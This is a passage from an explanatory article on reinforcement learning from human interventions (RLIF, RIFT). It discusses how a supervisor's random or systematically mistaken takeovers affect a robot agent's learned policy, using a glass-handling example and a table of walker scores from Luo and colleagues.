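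RLIF's results with false stops show no steady decline in performance. One possible reason is that random stops effectively penalize every additional step, which discourages the agent from hovering to avoid the ground. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the margins of error are wide.

These errors were all equally likely wherever they could occur, but people tend to repeat the same mistake in the same place. In the glass example, suppose the supervisor stops C and D for good reasons but also always stops the careful pass A, because she mistakes it for the start of a collision. With the good prior policy, RIFT with a very small ω leaves only B and E, with probabilities 0.857 and 0.143. Takeovers disappear, but the average value is 0.857 × 9 = 7.71, slightly below the 7.80 the arm earned before training. Recording more of her stops would not raise this average.

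### A supervisor with poor judgement

Luo and colleagues tested a systematic error of this sort on the simulated two-legged walker. RLIF's simulated supervisor judges the agent using a reference value function. They trained this function on data from experts at 110, 60 or 10 per cent of the standard score, making it less accurate at each lower level. The last column repeats their scores for takeovers at random moments.

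| Expert who takes control | 110% reference | 60% reference | 10% reference | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 108.99 | 85.91 | 78.90 | 106.51 |
| Middle | 99.66 | 71.21 | 38.78 | 75.62 |
| Weakest | 102.85 | 66.80 | 33.55 | 19.11 |

The middle expert's skill is unclear because the paper pairs the same score, 99.66, with a skill of about 40 per cent in this test and about 70 per cent in the main results.

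When the least accurate reference replaced the most accurate one, RLIF's score fell by 30 points with the best expert and by almost 70 with the weakest.

With the best expert, both of the less accurate references led to lower average scores than random takeovers did. A poor judge may do more harm than a random one because it can keep penalising the same good action, whereas random penalties fall on good and bad actions alike. The evidence for this is weak, since the score of 78.90 has a margin of 50 points and the random supervisor may have taken over at a different rate from the others. Still, an engineer shouldn't assume that a poor judge is better than chance.
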